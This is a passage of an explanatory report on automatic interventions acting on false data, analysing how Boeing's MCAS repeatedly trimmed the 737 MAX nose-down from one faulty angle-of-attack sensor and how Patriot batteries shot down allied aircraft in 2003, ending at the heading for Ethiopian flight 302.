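# Automatic interventions acting on false data: Boeing's MCAS and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns of allied aircraft

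## Automatic intervention and the two systems in outline

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 came down near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019. All 189 people on the first flight and all 157 on the second died, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On both flights, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army batteries of the Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet on 2 April. In both cases, Patriot displays had shown a hostile missile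 that did not exist. The shootdowns killed three aircrew, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense.

This report covers airliner software and a missile battery together because in each case a computer applied a rule to data about the outside world, and the data or the rule was wrong. The people who could have prevented the result had very little time to discover the error.

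The fault differed from case to case. MCAS received a false sensor value. In the Tornado's case, the radar had detected a real object, but the rule for recognising missiles was too broad and the aircraft's identification equipment sent no reply. In the Hornet's case, there may have been no object where the radar reported a missile.

### The parts of an automatic intervention

An automatic intervention is an action that a machine starts by itself because its data indicate a danger. It has five parts. The input is what the machine measures or receives. The trigger rule is the condition on that input that starts the action, plus any condition for ending or repeating it. The third part is the action and its authority, which is how far the machine may move a control or how much force it may use. The fourth is the information people get from displays, warnings or the feel of the controls. The fifth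 is the override, which covers how a person can prevent, stop or reverse the action and how long they have to do so before it is too late.

Automatic emergency braking in a car is a familiar example. The input is the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast it is shrinking, and the trigger rule is a minimum time left before impact. If the time falls below that minimum, the system applies the brakes, up to some maximum force, and sounds a chime. On many cars, the driver can cancel the braking by pressing hard on the accelerator.

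How much harm a fault in one part does depends on the other parts. A false input does little harm if the machine's authority is small, or if the display makes the error plain and the override is quick. It can kill when the machine's authority is large and the person in charge cannot tell what is happening.

### Angle of attack, stall and stabilizer trim

*Angle of Attack Awareness*, a fact sheet from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines the angle of attack as the angle between the relative wind (the oncoming air) and the wing's chord, a straight line from leading edge to trailing edge. This differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon. An aircraft that sinks fast with its nose level has a high angle of attack because it meets the air from below.

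Lift and drag both increase with the angle of attack, up to a critical value. Beyond it, the air separates from the wing's upper surface and lift falls. This is a stall, and unless the angle is reduced, it can lead to loss of control and a sudden loss of height. The FAA stresses that a stall depends on the angle and can happen at any airspeed, although pilots often speak of a "stalling speed".

Pilots cannot see the angle of attack directly, so aircraft carry sensors to measure it. According to the SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, the 737 MAX has two independent sensors, one on each side, each with a small vane that turns with the passing air. A high reading can set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Lowering the nose corrects a stall, so an automatic system that responds to a falsely high reading as if it were true will push an aircraft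 that is flying normally towards the ground.

The pilot of a 737 raises or lowers the nose by moving the control column, which moves the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the horizontal tail. The whole horizontal tail surface, the stabilizer, can also tilt. This tilt, called stabilizer trim, sets the aircraft's tendency to pitch up or down. Pilots adjust it with switches on the control wheel so that the aircraft holds its attitude without steady pressure on the column. If the stabilizer is far out of position, a pilot has to pull hard just to stay level, and if it moves far enough, the elevator can no longer compensate. Two cutout switches cut electric power to the trim motor, after which the crew must trim by hand.

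According to the NTSB, Boeing added MCAS because the new model's larger engines and their housings tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer to pitch the nose down when a single sensor's reading passed a threshold.

When the FAA (2020) reviewed the aircraft after the crashes, it drew up seven safety issues, and five of them fall one to each part of the scheme above:

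| Part | What the FAA found in the original MCAS |
|---|---|
| Input | Erroneous data from a single angle-of-attack sensor could activate it |
| Trigger rule | While the false reading lasted, each use of the pilots' trim switches reset MCAS, and a new command followed five seconds later |
| Action and authority | Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from wherever it stood, so repeated commands added up to more than the elevator could counter |
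| What people are shown | The alert for disagreement between the two sensors worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator |
| Override | Neither crew managed to deal effectively with the stabilizer movement and the other cockpit effects of the sensor failure |

The remaining two issues were a separate, extremely remote computer failure that could also move the stabilizer, and maintenance procedures that had failed to detect a miscalibrated sensor.

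### Tracks, classification and friend-or-foe signals

A radar sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. Its computer links successive echoes into a track, a record of one moving object's position, speed and direction. The computer infers that the echoes came from one object, and it can be wrong. It can combine echoes from two objects into one track, or interference can make it create a track when no object is there.

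Patriot's computer next classifies the track, inferring the kind of object from features such as speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Two of the possible classes matter here. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's signal, so a Patriot crew would see one as an attack on themselves. A tactical ballistic missile is a short-range missile that follows a ballistic path to its target and leaves the defenders very little time to respond.

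These labels also determined what a battery was permitted to fire on. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriot's task in the 2003 war was defence against tactical ballistic missiles. It could also fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defence, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. Changing a track's label from "aircraft" to either kind of missile therefore made it a target the battery could engage.

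Identification friend or foe (IFF) is meant to catch such mistakes. An interrogator sends a coded radio challenge, and equipment on a friendly aircraft returns a coded reply. IFF has five modes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes two that are relevant to the Tornado: Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and Mode 4, which is encrypted.

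A valid encrypted reply to a challenge is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft also fails to reply if its transponder is broken or if it has received no challenge in a mode it can answer. This evidence is weaker the more often the equipment fails, and the Defense Science Board judged that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many earlier training exercises. Even so, the lack of a reply was one of the criteria Patriot used to classify a target as a hostile missile.

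In the same scheme, Patriot's inputs are radar echoes and IFF replies. Its trigger rule combines the classification criteria with the rules of engagement, the orders that define when a crew may fire. The crew see a symbol on a screen. Patriot differs most from MCAS in its action. A stabilizer movement can be small or large and pilots can trim it back, whereas a launch is all or nothing. An operator can abort the interceptor in flight, but only in the short time before it reaches its target.

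### In-the-loop and supervisory control

"Automatic" can describe several ways of sharing control between people and a machine. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot system for decades, distinguishes two of them. Under in-the-loop control, people keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. Under supervisory control, the machine runs the operation while a person sets goals, monitors the machine and intervenes when necessary.

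In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The same operator may sit at the same screen in both modes, but if that operator does nothing, perhaps from doubt or lack of time, Patriot fires only in automatic mode.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan devised a finer scale with ten levels of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) sets out for air defence commanders. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the operator. These cases lie in the middle of the scale. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, at level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7 it acts first and then informs the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is close to level 5 and its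 automatic mode to level 6.

MCAS is harder to classify. It acted without pilot approval or a veto period, which puts it at level 7 or above, yet the pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer with their trim switches at any moment. It also ran while they were flying by hand. Hawley and colleagues use Sheridan's term "shared control" for an arrangement in which a person and a computer control different aspects of a system at the same time. The term fits MCAS because the pilots controlled the column while MCAS moved the stabilizer. The pilots could tell that the stabilizer was moving from the turning trim wheel, the heavier column and the dropping nose, but these signs didn't show why it was moving.

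There are good reasons to automate this much. Hawley is sceptical of how the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, but accepts that a ballistic missile engagement is too complex and too short for people to conduct step by step, and that a large salvo could overwhelm them.

### False value, broad rule, false track

On the two 737 MAX flights, MCAS followed its rule but acted on a false sensor reading. The left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout, and the gap on the Ethiopian aircraft was even larger. One can also criticise the rule for relying on a single sensor.

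The radar tracked a real aircraft, and nothing in the British inquiry suggests that it mismeasured the Tornado's flight. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, the inquiry board concluded that the Tornado's profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. Those criteria were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and fitted to the known Iraqi threat. The aircraft also gave no IFF reply, because of a fault its crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes.

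*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story on the American investigation, attributes the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But the lack of a reply does not by itself make an aircraft look like a missile. The system's criteria for identifying missiles also had to be broad enough to include an ordinary descent, so the British account is more complete.

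Accounts differ on why a Patriot shot down the Hornet. US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, as Thomas Ricks reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). That would make it another misclassification of a real object, which is also how Hawley (2007) described it in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Ten years later, Hawley said instead that electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track, and that the interceptor, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected target, had found the Hornet.

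The later version explains how anyone could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile, which Central Command's public summary did not. However, it is one man's retrospective account and conflicts with his earlier wording, so a false track is plausible here but not established.

This distinction affects whether a second sensor helps. A second angle-of-attack sensor can reveal a false value when its reading differs from the first sensor's. A second radar pointed at the Tornado would only have confirmed that something was there, and a broad rule applied to its data could have produced the same wrong label. A second radar does help against a false track, provided the same interference does not reach both radars.

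The two shootdowns also differ in who fired. The Patriot system classified the Tornado automatically, but the crew decided to launch the missile. They had about a minute to decide and believed they were acting in self-defence. For the Hornet, Hawley describes batteries in automatic mode that fired once their launchers were made ready, on an order meant only as preparation, but in Central Command's version the command centre ordered the launch. "Automatic engagement" is therefore the wrong term for the Tornado shootdown and a disputed one for the Hornet.

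## How MCAS turned one angle reading into nose-down trim

### Why the 737 MAX needed MCAS

The nose-up tendency that MCAS was meant to offset came from the size and position of the new engines. Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward than those of the previous model, the 737 Next Generation, according to the FAA. At a high angle of attack, their housings produce some lift of their own ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which raises the nose further. Boeing's tests and analysis revealed the problem during preliminary design, as the NTSB recounts, at high angles of attack and middling Mach numbers. (The Mach number is the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound.)

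The problem was how the aircraft would feel to its pilot. Certification rules require the column to resist increasingly as the pilot pulls back to tighten a turn or slows towards a stall. This makes it hard to stall the aircraft or overload its wings by accident. In turns, engineers measure the resistance as stick force per g, the extra pull needed for each extra unit of load factor, which is the ratio of the wing's lift to the aircraft's weight. On the MAX, the engine housings helped raise the nose, so the pilot would not have had to pull as hard. The FAA lists five rules that require more column force than the MAX would have had without MCAS. The shortfall occurred only in small areas of flight that airliners normally avoid, close to a stall and in hard manoeuvres.

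MCAS supplied the missing resistance indirectly, by tilting the front edge of the stabilizer upwards. This pushed the tail up and the nose down, so a pilot had to pull harder to hold the same angle. Without MCAS, the feel of the column did not meet the rules, but MCAS was not a stall-recovery system. According to the FAA, tests after the accidents confirmed that the aircraft's basic stall characteristics met the rules with or without it.

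Boeing also had a commercial reason for adding MCAS. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the Lion Air crash, Boeing needed MCAS to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. Boeing studied several remedies, changed some of the aerodynamics and then added MCAS to the 737's existing Speed Trim System, software that moves the stabilizer in manual flight as the aircraft speeds up or slows down. 737 pilots were therefore used to seeing the trim wheel turn on its own.

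### The original algorithm

MCAS ran in the aircraft's flight control computers. Its inputs were the angle of attack, the Mach number, the true airspeed, the rate at which the nose was rising or falling, the flap position and a signal showing whether the aircraft was in the air. From the descriptions that KNKT and the FAA give, the logic on the aircraft that crashed ran as follows:

1. The computer checks that the aircraft is airborne, the autopilot is off and the flaps are fully up. Otherwise MCAS stays inactive.
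2. It compares the angle of attack with a threshold that depends on the Mach number.
3. If the angle is above the threshold, it calculates a nose-down movement from the angle and the Mach number. The largest possible movement is 2.5 degrees, at low Mach numbers.
4. It moves the stabilizer nose-down by that amount, at 0.27 degrees per second.
5. When the angle falls below a reset threshold, it moves the stabilizer back to its original position, and MCAS is ready for the next event.
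6. If a pilot uses the electric trim switches at any point, the stabilizer obeys the pilot instead, and MCAS resets. If the angle still reads high five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, the computer goes back to step 3 and issues a new command.

At 0.27 degrees per second, a 2.5-degree movement takes a little over nine seconds. Boeing gave pilots the same figures after the Lion Air crash, according to The Air Current's *What is the Boeing 737 Max Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System?*. The first automatic movement lasted ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one, so both were at or near the maximum.

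When the sensor reads correctly, MCAS works as a closed loop. Suppose a pilot banks steeply and pulls back on the column until the angle of attack passes the threshold. MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down, and the column gets heavier. When the pilot rolls level and relaxes the pull, the angle falls and MCAS moves the stabilizer back. The aircraft feels normal throughout, so the pilot has no reason to touch the trim.

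A constant, falsely high reading makes MCAS move the stabilizer when the aircraft's actual angle is normal. It also prevents the return in step 5, because the reading stays high however far the nose drops. The stabilizer then remains where MCAS left it until a pilot moves it.

Step 6 is harder to justify. KNKT traces it to Boeing's assumption that a pilot who felt the column grow heavy would hold the trim switch until the force had gone and the aircraft was back in neutral trim. If pilots always did this, resetting MCAS at each release of the switch would be harmless, because each new command would start from the same position as the last. But the algorithm did not check whether the pilot had trimmed all the way back, so a tap on the switch reset MCAS as completely as a ten-second correction.

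### One vane, one computer

The 737 MAX has two flight control computers. Both contained the MCAS software, but only one, the master, ran it on any given flight. The left computer became the master when the crew powered up the aircraft, and the role then alternated with each flight. Each computer received its angle of attack from the sensor on its own side, through an air data unit that corrected the value, so MCAS used only the sensor on the master's side.

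MCAS used only one sensor on any given flight, although the NTSB's description of it responding to a high value from "either" sensor is true of the design as a whole. The Lion Air accident flight was the aircraft's first of the day, so the left computer was master, and the left sensor was the faulty one. Had the right computer been master, MCAS would have received a correct angle despite the fault. An aircraft with one bad sensor could therefore have malfunctioned only on every other flight if it made several flights between power-ups.

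Each sensor contained two devices called resolvers, which separately measured the rotation of a shaft turned by the vane. One resolver supplied the air data unit and through it MCAS, while the other supplied the computer that operates the stick shaker. Both receiving computers monitored the resolvers' circuits and rejected signals with an electrical fault, such as a broken wire, but a miscalibrated sensor or a bent vane causes no such fault. The FAA calls the result "valid erroneous" data, a wrong number that passes every check on the circuit. Because both resolvers measure the same vane, the second gave no protection against this kind of error, which can also set off the stick shaker. A pilot could then mistake the shaking column for independent confirmation of a stall.

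Only a comparison with the opposite sensor would have exposed the error, and MCAS did not make one. The display computers received both angles, and their software could show a warning when the two differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds, but only on aircraft with the optional indicator.

According to KNKT, MCAS could rely on one sensor because Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", the second-lowest of four severity levels, and the rules did not require a second sensor at that level. Boeing could also argue that the fault was rare. It counted 25 activations of the stick shaker during or shortly after take-off, most of them due to angle-of-attack failures, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours across the 737 fleet, or roughly one per ten million hours. KNKT thought these same events should have led Boeing to foresee a bad sensor and assess what MCAS would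 do with it. KNKT's argument is stronger. On earlier 737s, a false high angle shook the column and corrupted some of the instruments, but on the MAX it also moved the stabilizer. Boeing could therefore use the old record to estimate how often the fault would occur, but could learn little from it about how much harm the fault would do.

### The extension to low speed in 2016

Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in high-speed wind-up turns, in which a pilot progressively tightens a turn so that the load on the wings keeps rising. Test pilots fly these turns, but airline pilots hardly ever would. Two people involved in the early design said the aim was to give the system as little authority as possible, according to The Seattle Times' *The Inside Story of MCAS*, and the limit was 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. Boeing's KC-46 military tanker already had a system of the same name that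 also moved the stabilizer in wind-up turns, though its design was very different.

In March 2016, Boeing decided to extend MCAS to low Mach numbers. Flight tests had shown that the aircraft also needed it when approaching a stall at low speed with the flaps up. Air flows over the tail with less force at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move farther for the same effect. Boeing therefore raised the limit on stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees, but kept the 0.6-degree limit for high speeds.

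| | Early design | After the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Where MCAS acted | High speeds | High and low speeds |
| Largest single movement | 0.6° | 0.6° at high speed, 2.5° at low speed |
| Share of the 4.2° of nose-down travel | About 14% | Up to about 60% |

The last row compares each limit with the 4.2 degrees that the stabilizer can move nose-down from its central position, the comparison KNKT uses. A single command could now use more than half of that travel.

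The stabilizer may also have moved faster after the change. AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development* gives ten seconds for both the old 0.6-degree movement and the new 2.5-degree one, which would make the new movement about four times as fast. KNKT and the FAA describe only the final rate. That rate was unusual because automatic trim normally runs slowly with the flaps up and faster with them down, but MCAS used the faster setting even though it worked only with the flaps up.

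AVweb also reports that the early design used both the angle-of-attack vanes and accelerometers that measured load factor, to keep MCAS from activating by mistake, and that the redesign reduced the data it relied on. This was probably because load factor is high in a wind-up turn but close to normal in a slow, level approach to a stall. Boeing was extending MCAS to cover the slow approach, where a system that required a high load factor would not have worked.

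Dropping the load-factor requirement mattered because an accelerometer and a vane measure different things. An aircraft climbing gently after take-off has a load factor near one, whatever the reading from a miscalibrated vane. If the final version of MCAS had still required a high load factor, a bad vane alone would probably not have activated it in an ordinary climb. The early design's narrow purpose protected the aircraft as much as its small authority did, and the extension of MCAS weakened both protections.

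JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is a joint review by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. In its covering letter, the chair, Christopher Hart, singled out this change and asked whether poor communication had helped to hide the consequences of turning "a relatively benign system" into "a much more aggressive system". He asked the same about software that engineers design for one situation and then modify for another. The accidents involved the low-speed version, since both aircraft were only minutes into their flights when MCAS first acted.

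### Why pulling back did not stop MCAS

When the nose drops unexpectedly, a pilot pulls back on the column. On earlier 737s, pulling back moved the elevator to raise the nose and also stopped any electric trim that was pushing the nose down.

The second effect came from the column cutout switches, which sit in a module connected to each control column and are separate from the two cutout switches that the crew operate by hand. When a pilot moves the column far enough from its central position, the column switches interrupt any signal that would drive the stabilizer in the opposite direction to the elevator. If a fault drove the stabilizer nose-down, the pilot's natural reaction of pulling back stopped it, even before the pilot understood what was happening.

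According to *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on the aircraft systems blog Satcom Guru, Boeing had relied for some 60 years, since the 707, on the principle that pulling the column would limit a trim runaway. The company assumed that the pull would hold the movement to about 0.6 degrees and leave the elevator with plenty of reserve.

MCAS had to move the stabilizer nose-down at a high angle of attack, which a pilot reaches by pulling back on the control column. The ordinary cutout would have blocked MCAS every time, because it stops nose-down trim when the pilot pulls back. Boeing therefore changed the module on the first officer's side so that a signal from the flight control computer turned the cutout off while MCAS was active. The same signal set the trim motor to its faster rate.

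The bypass made sense when the reading was correct, because the pilot would be pulling towards a stall and MCAS was meant to add resistance. When the reading was false, the pilot was pulling because MCAS had pushed the nose down. The column position was the same in both cases, so the computer could not use it alone to distinguish them.

KNKT found that the captain of the Lion Air flight pulled back less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, yet the stabilizer kept moving for ten seconds in all. It moved about 2.5 degrees. If the column cutout had still worked, the movement would have stopped at roughly half a degree (two seconds at 0.27 degrees per second) for as long as he kept pulling, which is close to what Boeing had always assumed.

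That left the trim switches and the hand-operated cutout switches. Both required a further, deliberate action from a pilot who was already pulling back on the control column, which would have stopped the stabilizer on an older 737.

### Three activations with a constant false reading

The cockpit display shows the stabilizer's position in units, each equal to one degree of movement. Lower numbers mean more nose-down trim, and zero is the nose-down limit. KNKT found that the captain of the Lion Air flight could control the aircraft's altitude while he kept the trim above 5 units.

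The table's starting figures come from the same flight. The trim was at 5.4 units when the captain handed control to the first officer. MCAS then ran for eight seconds and moved it nose-down by 2.0 units, to 3.4. The first officer trimmed nose-up by only 0.2 units, to 3.6. The later rows are an illustration based on two assumptions, that the sensor keeps reading high and that each later MCAS command is also 2.0 units. The actual size of a command varied with speed. The columns differ only in how much the pilot trims back each time.

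| | Full correction (2.0) | Half correction (1.0) | Small correction (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| After first activation | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| After pilot's correction | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| After second activation | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| After pilot's correction | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| After third activation | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0 (limit) |

With full correction, the pilot's task is tiring and alarming, but the error does not grow from one activation to the next. With half correction, each cycle leaves the stabilizer one unit further nose-down. With the small correction, the third command drives it to the limit. The commands and the waits between them take a little over half a minute, plus the time the pilot spends on each correction.

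The general rule is simple. If the trim starts at *s*, each command moves it by *m* and each correction restores *c*, then after *n* activations it stands at

*s* − *nm* + (*n* − 1)*c*

unless it reaches zero first. Boeing's limit of 2.5 degrees applied to *m* and was never exceeded in the table. No limit applied to *n*. As long as *c* is smaller than *m*, the total keeps growing, and enough repetitions will take the stabilizer to the end of its travel.

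Raising MCAS's authority made this happen much sooner. With the early limit of 0.6 degrees and the same corrections of 0.2, the trim would still be at 4.0 units after three activations and would take 13 activations to reach zero. With the final limit of 2.5 degrees, KNKT calculated that two uncorrected cycles would move the trim to its maximum nose-down position. A limit on the trim's total distance from its starting position would have prevented the build-up in either version. The redesigned software has such a limit.

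The pilot's trimming caused MCAS to repeat its command. While the angle reading stayed high, only the trim switches could reset MCAS, so a pilot who never touched them would have received a single nose-down command. In the example, the stabilizer would then have stayed at 3.4 units, and the pilot would have had to pull steadily on the column to hold the nose up. A small correction was worse than none because it moved the stabilizer back only 0.2 units and allowed MCAS to apply another 2.0 units of nose-down trim.

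KNKT lists three ways a crew could counter this: stop using the electric trim, hold the switch long enough to fully retrim the aircraft each time, or cut power to the trim motor and turn the trim wheel by hand. The first goes against a pilot's training, because trimming is the normal response to a heavy control column. The second works only while the pilot keeps doing it. Only the third ends the cycle and still lets the crew trim the aircraft.

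## False angle readings and the crews' responses on three flights

### The replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft

The faulty left sensor had been on the Lion Air aircraft for less than a day when flight 610 crashed. An engineer in Denpasar, on Bali, had installed it on 28 October 2018 to replace a sensor that had a different fault.

On a flight from Tianjin two days earlier, warning flags had replaced the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display. The flags reappeared on later flights. KNKT had the old sensor examined and found a break in the wiring of one of its two resolvers, which failed when the sensor was cold. The aircraft's computers rejected the signal, so the captain lost his readings instead of receiving false ones. The replacement sensor passed the circuit checks, although its signal was wrong by 21 degrees.

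This second-hand unit came from a Boeing 737-900ER flown by the Malaysian airline Malindo Air. Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had replaced the unit's worn vane and recalibrated the unit in late 2017. The error probably dates from that repair. Each resolver should put out 45 degrees when the vane is at zero. Xtra checked this with an angle indicator that had a switch for "relative" mode, which subtracts a fixed offset from every reading.

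If a resolver is at 25 degrees when someone moves the switch to relative, the display drops to zero and then reads 25 degrees too low. A technician who turns the resolver until the display shows 45 has set it to 70. The final test uses the same indicator in the same mode, so the sensor passes. Investigators followed these steps on a new sensor and produced a 25-degree bias in both resolvers. Searchers never found the accident sensor, so this remains an inference, but it explains how a large, constant error could get through the shop's tests.

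The engineer in Denpasar could still have caught the error when he tested the sensor. The station lacked the recommended test fixture, so he used the manual's alternative method, moving the vane fully up, to the centre and fully down while reading the angle on a computer. He said the result was satisfactory but did not write down the values, although his company's procedures required it. He later gave investigators photographs of the test, but KNKT established that they showed a different aircraft.

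Boeing and the US investigators then tried the same method on a sensor deliberately biased by about 33 degrees. The computer showed −31.9 degrees at the centre, where the manual allows 5 degrees either way, and rejected the reading at the lower stop. A bias of 21 degrees would also have been far outside the tolerance. KNKT could not establish that the engineer had performed the test properly.

### How one angle disturbed the other instruments

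An aircraft works out its altitude and airspeed from air pressure, but the air flowing around the fuselage distorts the pressure at the measuring ports. On the 737 MAX, each air data unit uses the angle of attack from its own side in these calculations. A false angle on the left therefore also made the captain's altitude and airspeed wrong, although the pressure sensors were working. Other systems used the same angle, and their warnings appeared together:

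| What the crew saw or felt | How the false angle caused it |
|---|---|
| Stick shaker | The left stall-warning computer calculated that the wing was close to a stall |
| IAS DISAGREE | The two indicated airspeeds differed by more than 5 knots for over 5 seconds |
| ALT DISAGREE | The two altitudes differed by more than 200 feet for over 5 seconds |
| FEEL DIFF PRESS light | A device that changes the column forces at high angles of attack ran for more than 30 seconds |
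| Merged red-and-black bands on the captain's speed scale | The calculated minimum speed rose until it met the maximum |

None of these warnings referred to the angle of attack, and some contradicted each other. The stick shaker indicated the aircraft was too slow, yet the nose was nearly level and the speed was high.

The obvious checklist, Airspeed Unreliable, suited this fault badly. It requires the crew to get the aircraft "in trim and stabilized" and then compare the airspeed indicators with a table, which is impossible while MCAS keeps moving the stabilizer. An indicator also counts as unreliable only if it is off by more than 20 knots. On flight 610 the two sides differed by about 15 knots, so the crew might have finished the comparison without finding either indicator unreliable.

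### The missing AOA DISAGREE alert

An AOA DISAGREE alert would have identified angle of attack as the faulty reading. Boeing introduced the alert on the previous 737 model in 2006 at customers' request and meant it to be standard on the MAX. But a mistake in the display software, which another company wrote for Boeing, limited the alert to aircraft with the optional angle-of-attack indicator. Only about 20 percent of airlines had bought the indicator, and Lion Air had not.

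Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety, reasoning that pilots fly by airspeed, altitude and attitude and that the alert was supplementary. It scheduled the correction for a software update in 2020. The procedure for the alert contained no crew actions.

That reasoning is somewhat persuasive for the flights themselves, where the alert would have been one more message among many, but it leaves out maintenance. A crew that saw AOA DISAGREE would probably have written it in the maintenance log, and the corresponding repair task includes measuring the sensor's angle, unlike the tasks for IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE. The missing alert therefore mattered most on the night between the two Lion Air flights.

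### Denpasar to Jakarta, 28 October 2018

Lion Air flight 043 left Denpasar late that evening with 182 passengers and a crew of seven. The engineer had told the captain about the new sensor. An off-duty first officer, also qualified on the MAX, sat behind the pilots in the cockpit jump seat.

The stick shaker began at lift-off and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. At around 400 feet the captain saw the airspeed warning. He held the nose at 15 degrees with take-off thrust and handed control to the first officer. He then compared the displays with the standby instrument and concluded that his own were wrong, but at that point the crew did not know why.

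MCAS started after the flaps came up. While the captain was reaching for the checklist, the pilot in the jump seat warned him that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the control column was heavy, and after three automatic movements he said it was too heavy to hold back. The captain noticed that each time the first officer stopped trimming, the stabilizer moved nose-down a few seconds later. He treated this as a runaway stabilizer, an uncommanded movement for which 737 pilots memorize a procedure, and moved the cutout switches.

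KNKT counts 12 activations over 3 minutes 40 seconds before he first cut the power. A few minutes later he restored it, and the nose-down movement came back almost at once. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The captain had declared an urgency to air traffic control but decided to continue to Jakarta. None of the three checklists he had used contained an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport. KNKT calls the decision highly unusual. In Boeing's records of 27 stick-shaker events on 737s between 2001 and 2018, only five crews, including this one, continued to their destination.

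After landing, the captain recorded the airspeed disagreement, the altitude disagreement and the FEEL DIFF PRESS light in the maintenance log. He left out the stick shaker, which he thought the other problems had caused. He also left out the runaway stabilizer and the use of the cutout switches, which the crew had returned to their normal position.

The engineer in Jakarta worked from those three lines. He flushed the left pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector on the computer that sets the control column's feel, ran tests that passed, and released the aircraft at 02:30. The captain also wrote in an electronic safety report that the Speed Trim System had run in the wrong direction. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged that report at about 08:30, two hours after flight 610 crashed.

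### Lion Air flight 610

The next crew's cockpit recording contains no discussion of the logged problems. The captain had flu, and the airline had called the first officer at four in the morning for a flight that was not originally on his schedule. The stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway at 06:20, and the airspeed and altitude warnings followed within a minute. The first officer asked whether the captain wanted to return and got no reply. He reported a "flight control problem" to the controller, but neither pilot declared an emergency, and the controller then gave them eight heading changes.

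A little under two minutes after lift-off, the flaps were fully retracted and MCAS moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The aircraft lost about 600 feet. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed nose-up. Extending the flaps disabled MCAS, and for over two minutes the only automatic trim movements were short ones by the ordinary Speed Trim System. The crew then retracted the flaps again. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of why, and nothing suggests that either pilot had connected the flaps with the diving.

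The captain had asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed 57 seconds after lift-off. The first officer did not perform them, struggled to find the checklist and began reading it more than three and a half minutes later, just before MCAS resumed. Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS activated 21 times. Each time, the captain countered it with the trim switch, usually for several seconds, and he kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He had found by feel that this worked, but he did not tell the first officer, who was reading the checklist.

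At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. He did not mention that the aircraft needed constant nose-up trim. KNKT's recorder data give the last minute:

| Time | Trim movement | Trim afterwards (units) | First officer's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 06:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | about 3.5 | |
| 06:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb |
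| 06:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 06:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 06:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

The first officer twice called out that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging an altitude with the controller, answered "it's ok". The pull on the column peaked at 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms) but could not hold the nose up. By the time the first officer trimmed once more, for two seconds, the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. MCAS was starting another movement when the recording ended at 06:31:54, and neither pilot had touched the cutout switches.

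### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

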